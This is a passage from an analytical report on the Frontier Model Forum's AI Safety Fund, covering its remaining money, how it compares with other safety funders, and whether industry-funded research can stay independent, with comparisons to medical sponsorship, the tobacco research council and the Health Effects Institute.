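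Impala lists Meridian Prime's operating budget for 2024 as about $1.9 million. The first round of grants came to $4 million, so either Meridian Prime had paid out less than half of it by the end of that financial year or Impala's figure excludes grants. According to Impala's machine-written summary, no funder supplied half or more of the revenue, which would mean that no single company dominated the pool.

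### What is left

The Forum's own figures give a simple account of the fund:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Size of the fund | $12 million |
| First round, 12 grants | $4 million |
| Second round, 11 grants | $5.2 million |
| Left for running costs and further grants | $2.8 million |

The last figure is a maximum for new grants because it doesn't subtract the cost of running the fund, which neither Meridian nor the Forum has published. Running costs of 5% of the total would leave $2.2 million, enough for four grants at the second round's average of about $470,000, while costs of 15% would leave $1 million, enough for two. If the fund had only a little over $10 million, the figure the Forum still uses on its website, there might not be enough left after costs for even one grant of that size.

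In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said it would spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but it did not say what the bottlenecks were. Small, targeted grants are a sensible use for a sum this size, since another open competition would make applicants do a lot of work for a handful of awards.

There is no sign that the Forum spent any of it in the first eight months of 2026. In August, its page about the fund still showed two rounds, and in September its news list had nothing on the fund after December 2025. An unannounced grant is possible, since the fund was also slow to name its first recipients.

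### Next to the companies' income

When the fund launched, some people who followed AI safety called it better than nothing but too small to matter much. Eric Schmidt contributed to the fund, and Schmidt Sciences, the research funder he founded with his wife Wendy, writes that funding for AI safety "falls far short of what's needed to address future risks".

The fund is now tiny compared with its founders' income. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies take in $10 million about every 53 minutes.

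That comparison is a bit unfair because the promise dates from 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller. But Microsoft already had revenue of about $212 billion in the year to June 2023, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had about $307 billion in 2023. Together they took in $10 million roughly every ten minutes. Most of that came from products such as search advertising and office software, but the companies could still have spent it on safety research.

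For OpenAI's nonprofit, however, $1 million was a substantial gift. It was 13% of the $7.6 million in grants that OpenAI reported for 2024, and the nonprofit ended that year with less than $15 million in total assets. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it valued the nonprofit's stake in the business at $130 billion. In March 2026, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $1 billion, which is 100 times the total that the eight contributors promised in 2023.

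The companies could easily have paid for a bigger fund. It is harder to tell whether a bigger fund would have produced more useful research, but other funders' spending is a better guide to that than the companies' earnings.

### Next to other funders

The closest comparison is with Open Philanthropy, a large US philanthropic grantmaker. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports spending roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for what AI agents can do. That is twice the AI Safety Fund's entire budget, spent on one type of test. OpenAI, Anthropic, and the US and British governments already use some of these benchmarks.

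Britain's Alignment Project is also larger. It has £27 million (roughly $36 million), according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, up from just over £15 million when it started in July 2025. The AI Safety Fund has grown by less than $2 million since its launch, going by the Forum's published totals.

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI, OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project is £5.6 million (about $7.5 million), more than seven times what its nonprofit gave the AI Safety Fund in 2024. OpenAI was evidently willing to put more into a shared pool, at least by the time it contributed to the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project is not a substitute for the fund, however, because it pays for research on making AI systems follow human intentions, while the fund mainly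 pays for tests of what they can do.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic backers, gives away more each year than the fund has had in total. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he funded $51 million of grants in 2024. He also pledged at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant programme. That is about as much as four leading AI companies and their philanthropic partners, including Tallinn, had promised for the whole AI Safety Fund.

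The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller funders, was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). At that pace, the AI Safety Fund's $12 million would have lasted a year. It has lasted about three, partly because the fund took so long to choose its grantees.

### Whether tests are cheap to build

A defender of the fund could argue that it doesn't need much money because benchmarks are cheap. First-round grants averaged about $333,000, and one of them, to SecureBio, helped produce the virology test that Anthropic and OpenAI both use. If that grant was near the average, it was very good value. Improving an existing benchmark can cost even less. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $37,000 grant to SecureBio for "AI Benchmark Improvements".

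This works best for sets of questions. Tests of agents need working software environments, tasks with many steps, and skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Open Philanthropy's $25 million paid for several projects, not one benchmark, but the total still suggests that covering even one area properly costs much more than a few hundred thousand dollars.

Uplift studies cost even more. The laboratory trial that the Forum funded separately would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended. At $25 an hour, paying participants alone would cost about $600,000, the most the fund offered for any project. Yet the gap between the benchmark scores and the laboratory results suggests that the field needs these studies most.

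Researchers also have to replace tests that have become too easy for new models, and tests like the bacterial benchmark need new expert grading for each model. A one-year grant can't pay for that grading every time a company releases a model. A $12 million fund can start many tests but not keep them all up to date.

### What the companies spend elsewhere

The fund is a small part of what its founders spend on safety. If a safety researcher at a leading AI company costs $1 million a year, including computing and overheads, $12 million would pay for 12 researchers for one year. The companies' own safety work must cost many times that. The companies also have access to unreleased models and can change how those models behave, so a dollar spent inside a company may sometimes achieve more than a dollar given to a university.

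The usual objection is that companies have little reason to fund research that benefits everyone. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that commercial incentives are often weaker for basic safety science than for improving products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or slow to arrive. This argument applies less to tests of dangerous capabilities, which companies need in order to decide whether to release a model, than to work that helps the whole field, such as finding out whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps real people. Outside researchers can also check a company's claims about itself, which its own staff can't do convincingly.

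Companies also make grants directly to researchers. In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave universities and research groups about $4.9 million for "superalignment", its name for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. That was nearly five times its gift to the AI Safety Fund. Counting only a company's payments to the fund would therefore understate its support for outside researchers, though most of these grants were not for the kind of testing the fund was set up to pay for.

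Some support comes as model access or computing rather than money. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, OpenAI let academic researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on their own data) in 2023. Schmidt Sciences supplements its safety grants with computing from the Center for AI Safety and model access from OpenAI. Model access can be worth more to a researcher than cash, since a grant can't buy access to a model that a company won't share. But it doesn't pay salaries, so it complements a grant fund more than it replaces one.

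### Whether there are enough good applicants

The best argument for keeping the fund small is that few people can do the work well, so the extra money in a larger fund might only pay for weaker projects. Two groups, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, won grants in both rounds, and several of the topics in the open calls have no obvious match among the winners. The fund also kept some of its money instead of funding a few more of the proposals it had received, which could mean the reviewers had run out of projects they liked.

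It could also mean that they were working to a budget. Meridian Prime had planned 8 to 10 projects of $350,000 to $600,000 each on biosecurity and cybersecurity, which implies $2.8 million to $6 million. It then added a third call, on agents and synthetic media, without announcing a budget for it. The fund spent $5.2 million across the three calls. If it had set aside roughly that amount from the start, it could have rejected good proposals because the money for the round had run out. The Forum may also have wanted to keep a reserve for urgent projects.

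More than 100 groups applied and about 90 got nothing, but some of the rejected proposals may have been bad, so the number of applications doesn't show whether there is enough money. The Forum could answer that question by publishing how many proposals its reviewers thought were worth funding. It could also publish how many of the rejected applicants who agreed to let other philanthropists see their proposals got money from them.

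Other funders' experience suggests that good applicants are not very scarce. Tallinn described the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money as "ridiculously contested" and was encouraging applicants to look for money elsewhere too. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards because it was short of money. EA Funds calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants its reviewers had earlier approved under its 2022 funding. It said it wanted to raise at least $10 million for the following year.

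The Alignment Project's rejection of 41 shortlisted teams is similar evidence, though some of them presumably had weak full proposals. Alignment also draws on mathematicians, economists and computer scientists, who are much easier to find than people who can run a virus laboratory or test the security of industrial equipment. The shortage of applicants is probably real for the most specialised biology and much milder for research on agents and ordinary computer security.

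The number of applicants also depends on the funding. A university won't hire staff to run uplift studies, and a young researcher won't specialise in them, if there is only one open competition in three years. A regular competition with quicker decisions would probably attract more good teams, even if the grants were no bigger.

### What a larger fund would cost

Funding all of the roughly 100 second-round proposals would have cost about $47 million at the average grant size. A yearly competition that funded the best quarter of 100 proposals would need about $12 million a year, as much as the fund has had in total since 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in that much in a little over an hour. Finding people to run the competition might be harder than finding the money, because they would have to judge as many proposals every year as the fund has judged in its only open competition, and do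 it much faster.

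## Whether research paid for by AI companies can be independent

The AI Safety Fund gave its grantees some protection from the companies that paid for it, but much of it consisted of promises made while Meridian ran the fund, and the Forum has not said whether they still apply. Grantees can probably report their results honestly. It is less clear whether researchers who distrust the companies, or who worry about different risks, had a fair chance of getting a grant.

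Companies that pay for research can influence it in four main ways. They can choose the topics, choose the researchers, control publication or access to their models, or leave researchers hoping for more money later. None of these requires anyone to falsify a result or act in bad faith.

| Route | Safeguard under Meridian | Documented? | Since the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | The topics in the calls were only examples, and researchers could suggest others through an online form | Yes | There has been no open call, and the Forum's page about the fund no longer offers the form |
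| Grantees | An outside administrator, a conflict-of-interest policy and a promise not to exclude critics | Yes, but the calls do not summarise the policy | The administrator has gone; the Forum has not said whether the rest applies |
| Publication | Open release by default | Yes, but the calls do not summarise the grant agreement | Unclear |
| Access to models | Projects mostly had to study deployed models, which the public can use | Yes | Unclear |
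| Future money | No single company decided whether to renew a grant | Yes, but any rule on grantees' other contracts would be in the conflict-of-interest policy | The money is still pooled, but the companies' representatives oversee the manager |

### Choosing the topics

A funder that chooses the topics rarely has to reject unwelcome research, because few people will propose it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if each exercise study was sound, together they make obesity look more like a problem with people's habits than with what food companies sell.

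The AI Safety Fund compares well with this, since it pays people to look for dangers in its funders' own products. But its biosecurity and cybersecurity calls were mostly about what criminals or terrorists might do with a model. They did not cover whether companies release models too early or give their safety teams enough authority. An industry has some reason to prefer research on harm caused by other people. The call on AI agents was better in this respect because it covered unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. A fund for technical research also can't be expected to study how companies are run.

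The reading lists in the calls are weak evidence of the companies' influence. Meridian Prime recommended papers by Anthropic and OpenAI to biosecurity applicants, and in its call on AI agents it recommended OpenAI's paper on governing them. But the companies have published a lot of the relevant research, and the lists also included work from universities and think tanks.

In April 2024, the fund said in a notice published by the Frontier Model Forum that it was "eager for input on the intended research agenda". The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects, which leaves less room for outside ideas. With such projects, choosing the topic may also mean choosing the researcher, since anyone who defines a very specific project often already knows who could do it.

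### Choosing the researchers

In all three calls, Meridian Prime promised that critical views of the funders would "not preclude" a proposal from winning. The promise was worth making but modest, because a reviewer could mark a critic down a little without breaking it. It also covers only applicants' opinions, not how the fund would treat a neutral applicant whose project was likely to embarrass a funder.

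Having an outside administrator was a stronger safeguard, because Meridian had no AI products to protect, but the fund no longer has one. The Frontier Model Forum's page about the fund used to describe both the research and the administration as independent. It now describes only the research that way.

A board of outsiders could have replaced some of what the fund lost. The Frontier Model Forum still promised a global advisory board in a 2024 version of *Our mission*, but the current version mentions only the member companies' board.

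### Controlling publication and access to models

The peer review and open release criteria in Meridian Prime's calls for proposals made it harder to suppress a result, but any right the fund had to delay a paper would be in the grant agreement.

The more dangerous the ability a researcher finds in a model, the stronger the safety reasons for withholding the details, and the more the model's developer would like them withheld. Whoever decides which details are too risky to publish should not work for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that the bacterial benchmark was waiting for an information hazard review, but it did not say who would do the review.

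The rule about deployed models reduces the companies' control over access. A researcher can pay to use a public model without asking the developer to approve the project. But a study that needs a model's filters switched off, like the laboratory trial, still depends on the developer, so companies can choose which researchers run the most informative tests.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how technology and tobacco companies fund universities. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that if companies can treat their systems as trade secrets, critical research is nearly impossible unless academics accept a conflict of interest. They see this as one of the main difficulties and would like laws that force companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

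### Hoping for more money

A grant can affect a researcher's career long after the project ends. *The ‘snowball effect’* (Mitchell and McCambridge, 2021) reports interviews with seven researchers who had taken money from the alcohol industry early in their careers. Much of the money came from grantmaking bodies funded by drinks companies or their trade associations, and these bodies are a fairly close parallel to the AI Safety Fund.

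All seven researchers said that the funders did not interfere with a project once they had awarded the grant. But the first grant often led to others, some without an open competition. Industry bodies later invited five of the seven to take expert advisory roles, and all five accepted. Some of these roles included helping decide who got the next grants. Senior colleagues with industry connections had often introduced the researchers to the funder, so the companies could keep recruiting through this network with little effort.

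Mitchell and McCambridge interviewed only seven researchers, all chosen because they had taken industry money, and some were recalling events from decades earlier. All seven had also won grants from outside the industry, and the interviews do not show that any of their results were wrong. The study is still useful because it explains how a grant with no conditions can lead to a long relationship with the funder. Several of the researchers also found that colleagues trusted their work less as attitudes to industry money changed, and the AI Safety Fund's grantees face the same risk.

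Some of those grantees already have other ties to the funding companies. Before the models were released, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Early access doesn't prove that a group has a paid contract, but a group known for testing the newest models would suffer if it lost that access. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the second round gave only names and project titles, so it doesn't show which grantees have contracts with the funders.

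Such ties are common in medicine, where researchers often disclose them. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* looked at 195 drug trials published in 2013. In 132 of them (67.7%), at least one lead investigator had a financial tie to the drug industry, and 39% of all the lead investigators reported payments for advice or consulting. If the Forum published a few lines about each grantee's contracts, other grants and special access, readers could make the same kind of count. That would cost almost nothing, and a tie does less damage if readers know about it from the start.

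### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes results comes from medical research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research paid for by others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

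| Outcome | Company-sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Cochrane's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate quality |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low quality |
| Results on harm favour the sponsor | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low quality |

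For example, if half of independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would. The figures on harm come from only four papers and are too uncertain to be of much use. Researchers in sponsored studies were also more likely to draw conclusions that did not match their results.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of Cochrane's standard checks of research methods, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane therefore concluded that these checks do not explain the bias. This suggests that peer review is not enough protection. A reviewer can confirm that a study answered its question properly and still miss that the sponsor chose a convenient question or left another study unpublished.

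Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

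Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

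The Forum announced its second-round projects before the results were out, which makes its list a little like a trial register. Anyone can check in a year or two whether all 11 grantees have published something. But readers can't tell from a title like "ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study" which models the researchers will test or what their main measure is, so the researchers could drop an awkward comparison unnoticed. The Forum could fix this by asking grantees to register those details before they start.

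The drug figures are a poor guide to how large any bias would be in AI research, partly because drug companies usually help run the trials they pay for. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without involving the sponsor or a contract research company. The AI Safety Fund's grantees are outside researchers working on projects they proposed themselves, at least in the second round.

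It is also harder to say what an AI company would like a study to find. A drug company wants its drug to do better than the alternatives. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge makes an AI model look less safe, but also more capable. The fund's contributors are also rivals, so a result that embarrasses Google might suit OpenAI. They share some interests, such as convincing the public that they can manage the risks. The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to expect some bias towards findings that suit the whole industry, but a weaker reason to expect favouritism towards one company.

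### What the critics say

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which raises money for AI safety research outside the big companies, used the AI Safety Fund as an example in *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written soon after the launch. It argued that companies have reasons to play down catastrophic risks, exaggerate their ability to prevent them, and prefer solutions that improve their finances. Researchers outside the companies may feel freer to disagree with them or say that one is behaving irresponsibly.

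It also argued that companies pay for the kinds of safety research they are already good at. It cited the AI Safety Fund's focus on red teaming and dangerous capabilities, and listed alignment theory, resistance to attacks, and research on the inner workings of small models as neglected. The second-round grants mostly support this argument. None of their titles mentions theory or the inner workings of models, although FAR.AI's project does deal with hostile users. Finally, it complained that companies fund established researchers and do little to train new ones. That is partly true of the AI Safety Fund, which made short grants and considered applicants' track records, though it was open to newcomers with especially promising projects.

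The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has an obvious interest in this argument, because its solution is to give money to organisations like itself. It also offered no data on whether company-funded researchers reach different conclusions. But the soundness of the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund wanted other funders to exist alongside the AI Safety Fund, which is sensible even if the AI Safety Fund is run perfectly.

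Abdalla and Abdalla criticize technology companies' funding of research more broadly. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. Counting past jobs at these companies and support from them during the professors' studies raises the figure to 32 of 33.

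These numbers measure only how widespread the money is, because the researchers did not test whether professors who had it wrote more favourable papers. The share with direct funding was also 58% among professors working on AI in general (48 of 83), so the companies do not seem to have singled out people who study ethics. The researchers could not find enough information on 44% of all the professors, and their data end in 2020, before the AI Safety Fund or Anthropic existed.

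Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the comparison with tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, because readers had not taken a conflict of interest in computer science seriously. They accept that the comparison is imperfect and do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research. The most important difference for the AI Safety Fund is that it was set up to study the harm from its contributors' products, whereas the tobacco industry's research council mostly avoided studying the harm from smoking.

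The paper has its own ties to industry. One author had been an intern at Google and received money from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI centre that gets about a third of its funding from industry. If those ties affected the paper, they presumably made it less critical. According to the paper, Google has used the same argument as its critics. In 2017 it questioned a campaign group's research on Google's links with academics because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had funded the group.

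One idea they raise is to let companies give money to national funding bodies or university departments, but not to individual researchers. The AI Safety Fund under Meridian was a weaker version of this, with a private nonprofit in place of a public body. The fund is further from that proposal under the Forum.

People who follow AI safety have also asked online how many full-time staff the Forum has, whom they answer to, who sits on its board, and whether the fund would have existed without it. They made no accusation against the Forum, and said that industry bodies range from little more than publicity to powerful, independent organisations. The Forum's annual report lists a board drawn entirely from companies, which does not support the case for independence.

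### The case for trusting the fund

The fund's defenders can point out that not all of its money comes from AI companies, since philanthropists gave at least $2 million. Some evidence from medicine suggests that mixed funding helps. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among 409 trials with industry sponsors, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those paid for by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

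The money may not explain that difference, because trials with mixed funding could differ in other ways, such as the treatments they test. And 80% is still very high. The philanthropists also have ties to the industry. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Outside money would be a better safeguard if it came with a vote on who gets the grants.

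Another argument is that the companies' expertise makes the research better. Their staff know which tests already exist, which ones have become too easy for current models, and which results would change a decision about releasing a model. A fund that ignored them might pay for tests that nobody uses. This is a good reason to ask the companies for advice, but they could comment on whether a proposal is technically sound and leave the funding decision to people who don't work for them.

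The best evidence that research paid for by the fund can be independent is that the fund has supported people whose findings the companies might not like. SecureBio's virology test showed that named models from several companies could outscore experts on potentially dangerous knowledge. FAR.AI won a grant after its researchers criticised Meta, although Meta isn't one of the fund's listed supporters. Apollo Research is a better example because it got a grant in November 2025, after Anthropic had published Apollo's advice that May not to release the early version of Claude Opus 4 it had tested. The bacterial benchmark is weaker evidence, since the researchers tested one open-weight model and did not name it.

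These cases show that the fund does not exclude everyone who embarrasses an AI company. They don't show that critics had an equal chance, because nobody outside the process has seen the roughly 90 rejected proposals. If 20 of 100 proposals came from critics and the fund chose 11 winners at random, at least one critic would win about 93% of the time. If the fund were biased, so that each critic had half the chance of any other applicant in every draw, at least one would still win about 75% of the time. A critic among the winners is therefore only weak evidence that the fund is fair.

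The rejected proposals would be much better evidence. The Forum can't simply publish them, because applicants may want to use their ideas elsewhere and some proposals describe sensitive research. But it could let an outside auditor read all the proposals and the reviewers' scores, check whether critics of the funders were funded less often than other applicants with similar scores, and publish the result. The auditor would also need to check the scores for bias, perhaps by asking new reviewers to score a sample of proposals without knowing who wrote them.

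## Other ways to pool company money for research

The AI Safety Fund is one of several ways to fund outside research with company money. Since 1980, vehicle makers have shared the cost of a research institute with the US government, under rules that prevent either from choosing the projects. Cigarette companies ran a research council for decades, and a federal judge later found that it had helped them deceive the public. Within AI, two researchers have proposed a levy on companies' spending, and OpenAI has run its own grant programme.

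### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) funds research on how air pollution, especially from vehicles, affects people's health. In 1977, changes to the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on bad terms. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) calls the result "dueling, defensive science". Greenbaum was HEI's president, so this is an insider's account. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed they needed research both sides could trust, and HEI opened in 1980.

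The EPA and the industry have typically each paid half of HEI's core budget. Both must approve the members of its board, none of whom can be a current employee of a sponsor. The board appoints two committees of scientists without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee runs open competitions, picks the winners and oversees their work. The Review Committee, which had no part in the study or its selection, examines the results and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with them.

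Sponsors influence the topics HEI studies. HEI consults them on a research plan every five years, when they also renew its funding. Greenbaum (2012) told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that HEI's committees can include people who have taken money from industry or the EPA, unless they have a real and current conflict of interest. A similar rule would suit AI, because banning anyone with past ties to the companies would exclude many of the best reviewers.

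HEI's researchers can publish in any journal, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis, including those that found no effect. HEI has a contractual right to see the underlying data. These requirements address the main problem in the psychiatric drug trials, where results that didn't suit the sponsor were less likely to be published.

Selecting and reviewing research this carefully is expensive. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) spent $4.8 million on research studies in its main programme in the year to June 2025, and another $1.2 million on planning, choosing and reviewing them, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). At the same ratio, the AI Safety Fund would have needed about $2.3 million to choose and review its $9.2 million of grants. That $2.3 million is most of the money the fund has left. HEI's total revenue that year was $13.3 million, more than the AI Safety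 Fund has had since it began.

The split between government and industry has also become less even, so a joint fund can't count on the government to keep paying its half. The EPA's grant for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. This cut the EPA's share of the two combined from 45% to 30%. HEI gives no reason for the drop in its annual report. The EPA was still HEI's largest funder overall because it paid another $5.1 million for separate research on energy.

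Independence may also make research less useful. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said that officials at the EPA and in the industry both thought HEI's work was objective and of high quality. But the EPA rated "at least 44 percent" of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and the auditors suggested that HEI and the EPA talk to each other more. A fund that kept AI companies at a distance could have the same problem.

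### The Six Cities reanalysis

The best-known test of HEI's independence came in the late 1990s. Researchers at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study of about 552,000 adults, using American Cancer Society data, found a 17% difference. In 1997, the EPA relied on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel.

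Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* explains that the limits threatened to be expensive, particularly for fossil-fuel power plants. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted outsiders to check the data, but the researchers had promised to keep participants' health records confidential. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise a reanalysis and agreed to share their data with whichever team HEI chose.

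The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how HEI chose that team. Its board appointed nine experts to run the project and ruled out anyone who had worked on either study. Thirteen teams applied. The experts first judged the teams' skills, then looked for conflicts of interest, such as doing research meant to support one side of the argument over the limits, working closely with the original researchers, or helping to write the EPA's review of the science. They picked a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Another team audited the original records, and a panel that included members of HEI's Review Committee checked the final results.

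Krewski's team got almost the same numbers as the original researchers: 28% instead of 26% for the six cities, and 18% instead of 17% for the larger study. It then looked for another explanation for the deaths by adding information on people's exercise, lung function and marital status, and on the cities' incomes, climates and hospital beds, but most of this made little difference.

The link between fine particles and deaths did weaken, though, when the team took sulfur dioxide into account. It also weakened when the team allowed for the tendency of nearby cities to have similar pollution and death rates. HEI published these complications with the main result and gave the original researchers space to respond in the same volume.

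HEI got half its money from vehicle makers and still confirmed the evidence for a rule that industry had attacked. But the other half came from the EPA, which had just based that rule on the original studies. A clear answer either way would have disappointed one of HEI's sponsors. The case therefore shows the advantage of having sponsors who want different answers, but it doesn't show that HEI would have gone against industry if industry had paid for everything. The AI Safety Fund's companies compete with each other, but none of its named contributors is a regulator.

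Britain's Alignment Project is closer to HEI because a government institute runs it and companies contribute. However, alignment research is less likely to produce findings that embarrass a contributor.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

A fund can have scientists on its board and still not be independent, as was the case with the tobacco industry's fund. By late 1953, at least five published studies of smokers had linked smoking to lung cancer. The cigarette companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a Scientific Advisory Board and gave grants to university researchers, many of whom did respectable work on general biology. This let the companies say they were paying for independent science while telling the public that the link with cancer was still in doubt.

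The council also funded research through Special Projects, which bypassed the advisory board. In its proposed findings in a fraud lawsuit against the companies, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) argued that the industry's lawyers recommended and administered these projects, and that the companies approved the lawyers' recommendations. The projects could produce research and expert witnesses for the companies to use in court.

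These were the government's allegations, but the judge, Gladys Kessler, agreed that lawyers had steered the science. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) discusses the Special Projects under the heading of joint research "Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers". Kessler wrote that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", in a passage reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

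Kessler held the companies liable for deceiving the public for more than 50 years. She found that they had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But she rejected the government's argument that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. In 2009, an appeals court upheld most of her findings on liability but threw out parts of the judgment. The ruling concerns what the companies and their lawyers did, and doesn't mean every scientist who took a grant from the council produced bad research.

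The tobacco case is a good reason to put every grant through the same process, even though there is no evidence that company lawyers have chosen the AI Safety Fund's projects. The fund chose its first grantees by invitation, and the Forum could award the remaining money the same way. If the Forum published who suggested each project and who approved it, outsiders could see that the companies had not bypassed the reviewers.

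### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the people who assess their models. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, both nonprofits concerned with AI risk. They compare the idea to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company.

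They suggest that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, meaning spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. That is one dollar in every 2,000. They put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion:

- $19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million
- $100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

A company at the bottom of that range would pay nearly as much as all eight contributors together promised the AI Safety Fund in 2023. Companies report capital spending every year, so the payments would presumably be annual, and they would rise as the companies built more. The common fund could then afford to keep running tests on new models, which the AI Safety Fund cannot afford to do.

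The formula favours companies that rent their computing, because their cloud providers buy the chips and build the data centres, leaving them with little capital spending of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied heavily on rented computing, so they could owe much less than Microsoft or Amazon, even though they develop some of the most capable models. Companies would also have to decide how much of a data centre counts as general-purpose AI, and each would have a reason to choose a low figure. Charging for all the computing a company uses to train and run its models, whether owned or rented, would be fairer but harder to check from published accounts.

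The proposal would not require companies to pay. Koivula and Tlaie would like the Forum to start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that undergo assessments. They also want to penalise companies that retaliate against assessors. But a voluntary fund has little power over a company willing to leave, and it can't make a company give assessors access to an unreleased model.

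The law could encourage AI companies to contribute to a common fund, as it did with vehicle makers. When the Health Effects Institute (HEI) began, the Clean Air Act already required vehicle makers to test their emissions, so they would have had to pay for research anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out cases in which companies need independent assessments. If regulators accepted only assessors the fund had chosen, companies would have a strong reason to pay into it.

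Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, and cite Meridian's administration of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. They published the proposal on 31 July 2025, eleven weeks after Meridian announced that it was closing. They say that the AI Safety Fund "initially" used this model, but don't explain why it stopped. The precedent shows that companies will accept an outside administrator, but also that they can easily lose one. A new fund would need a reserve to keep its administrator going, and a rule that any replacement must also be independent of the companies.

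The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning in 2026, would certify outside auditors, much as Koivula and Tlaie wanted their fund to decide who qualifies as an assessor. But press accounts of the plan don't mention a shared fund to pay the auditors. If each company still hired its own, even a well-qualified auditor could be afraid of losing a client.

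### Grants from a single company

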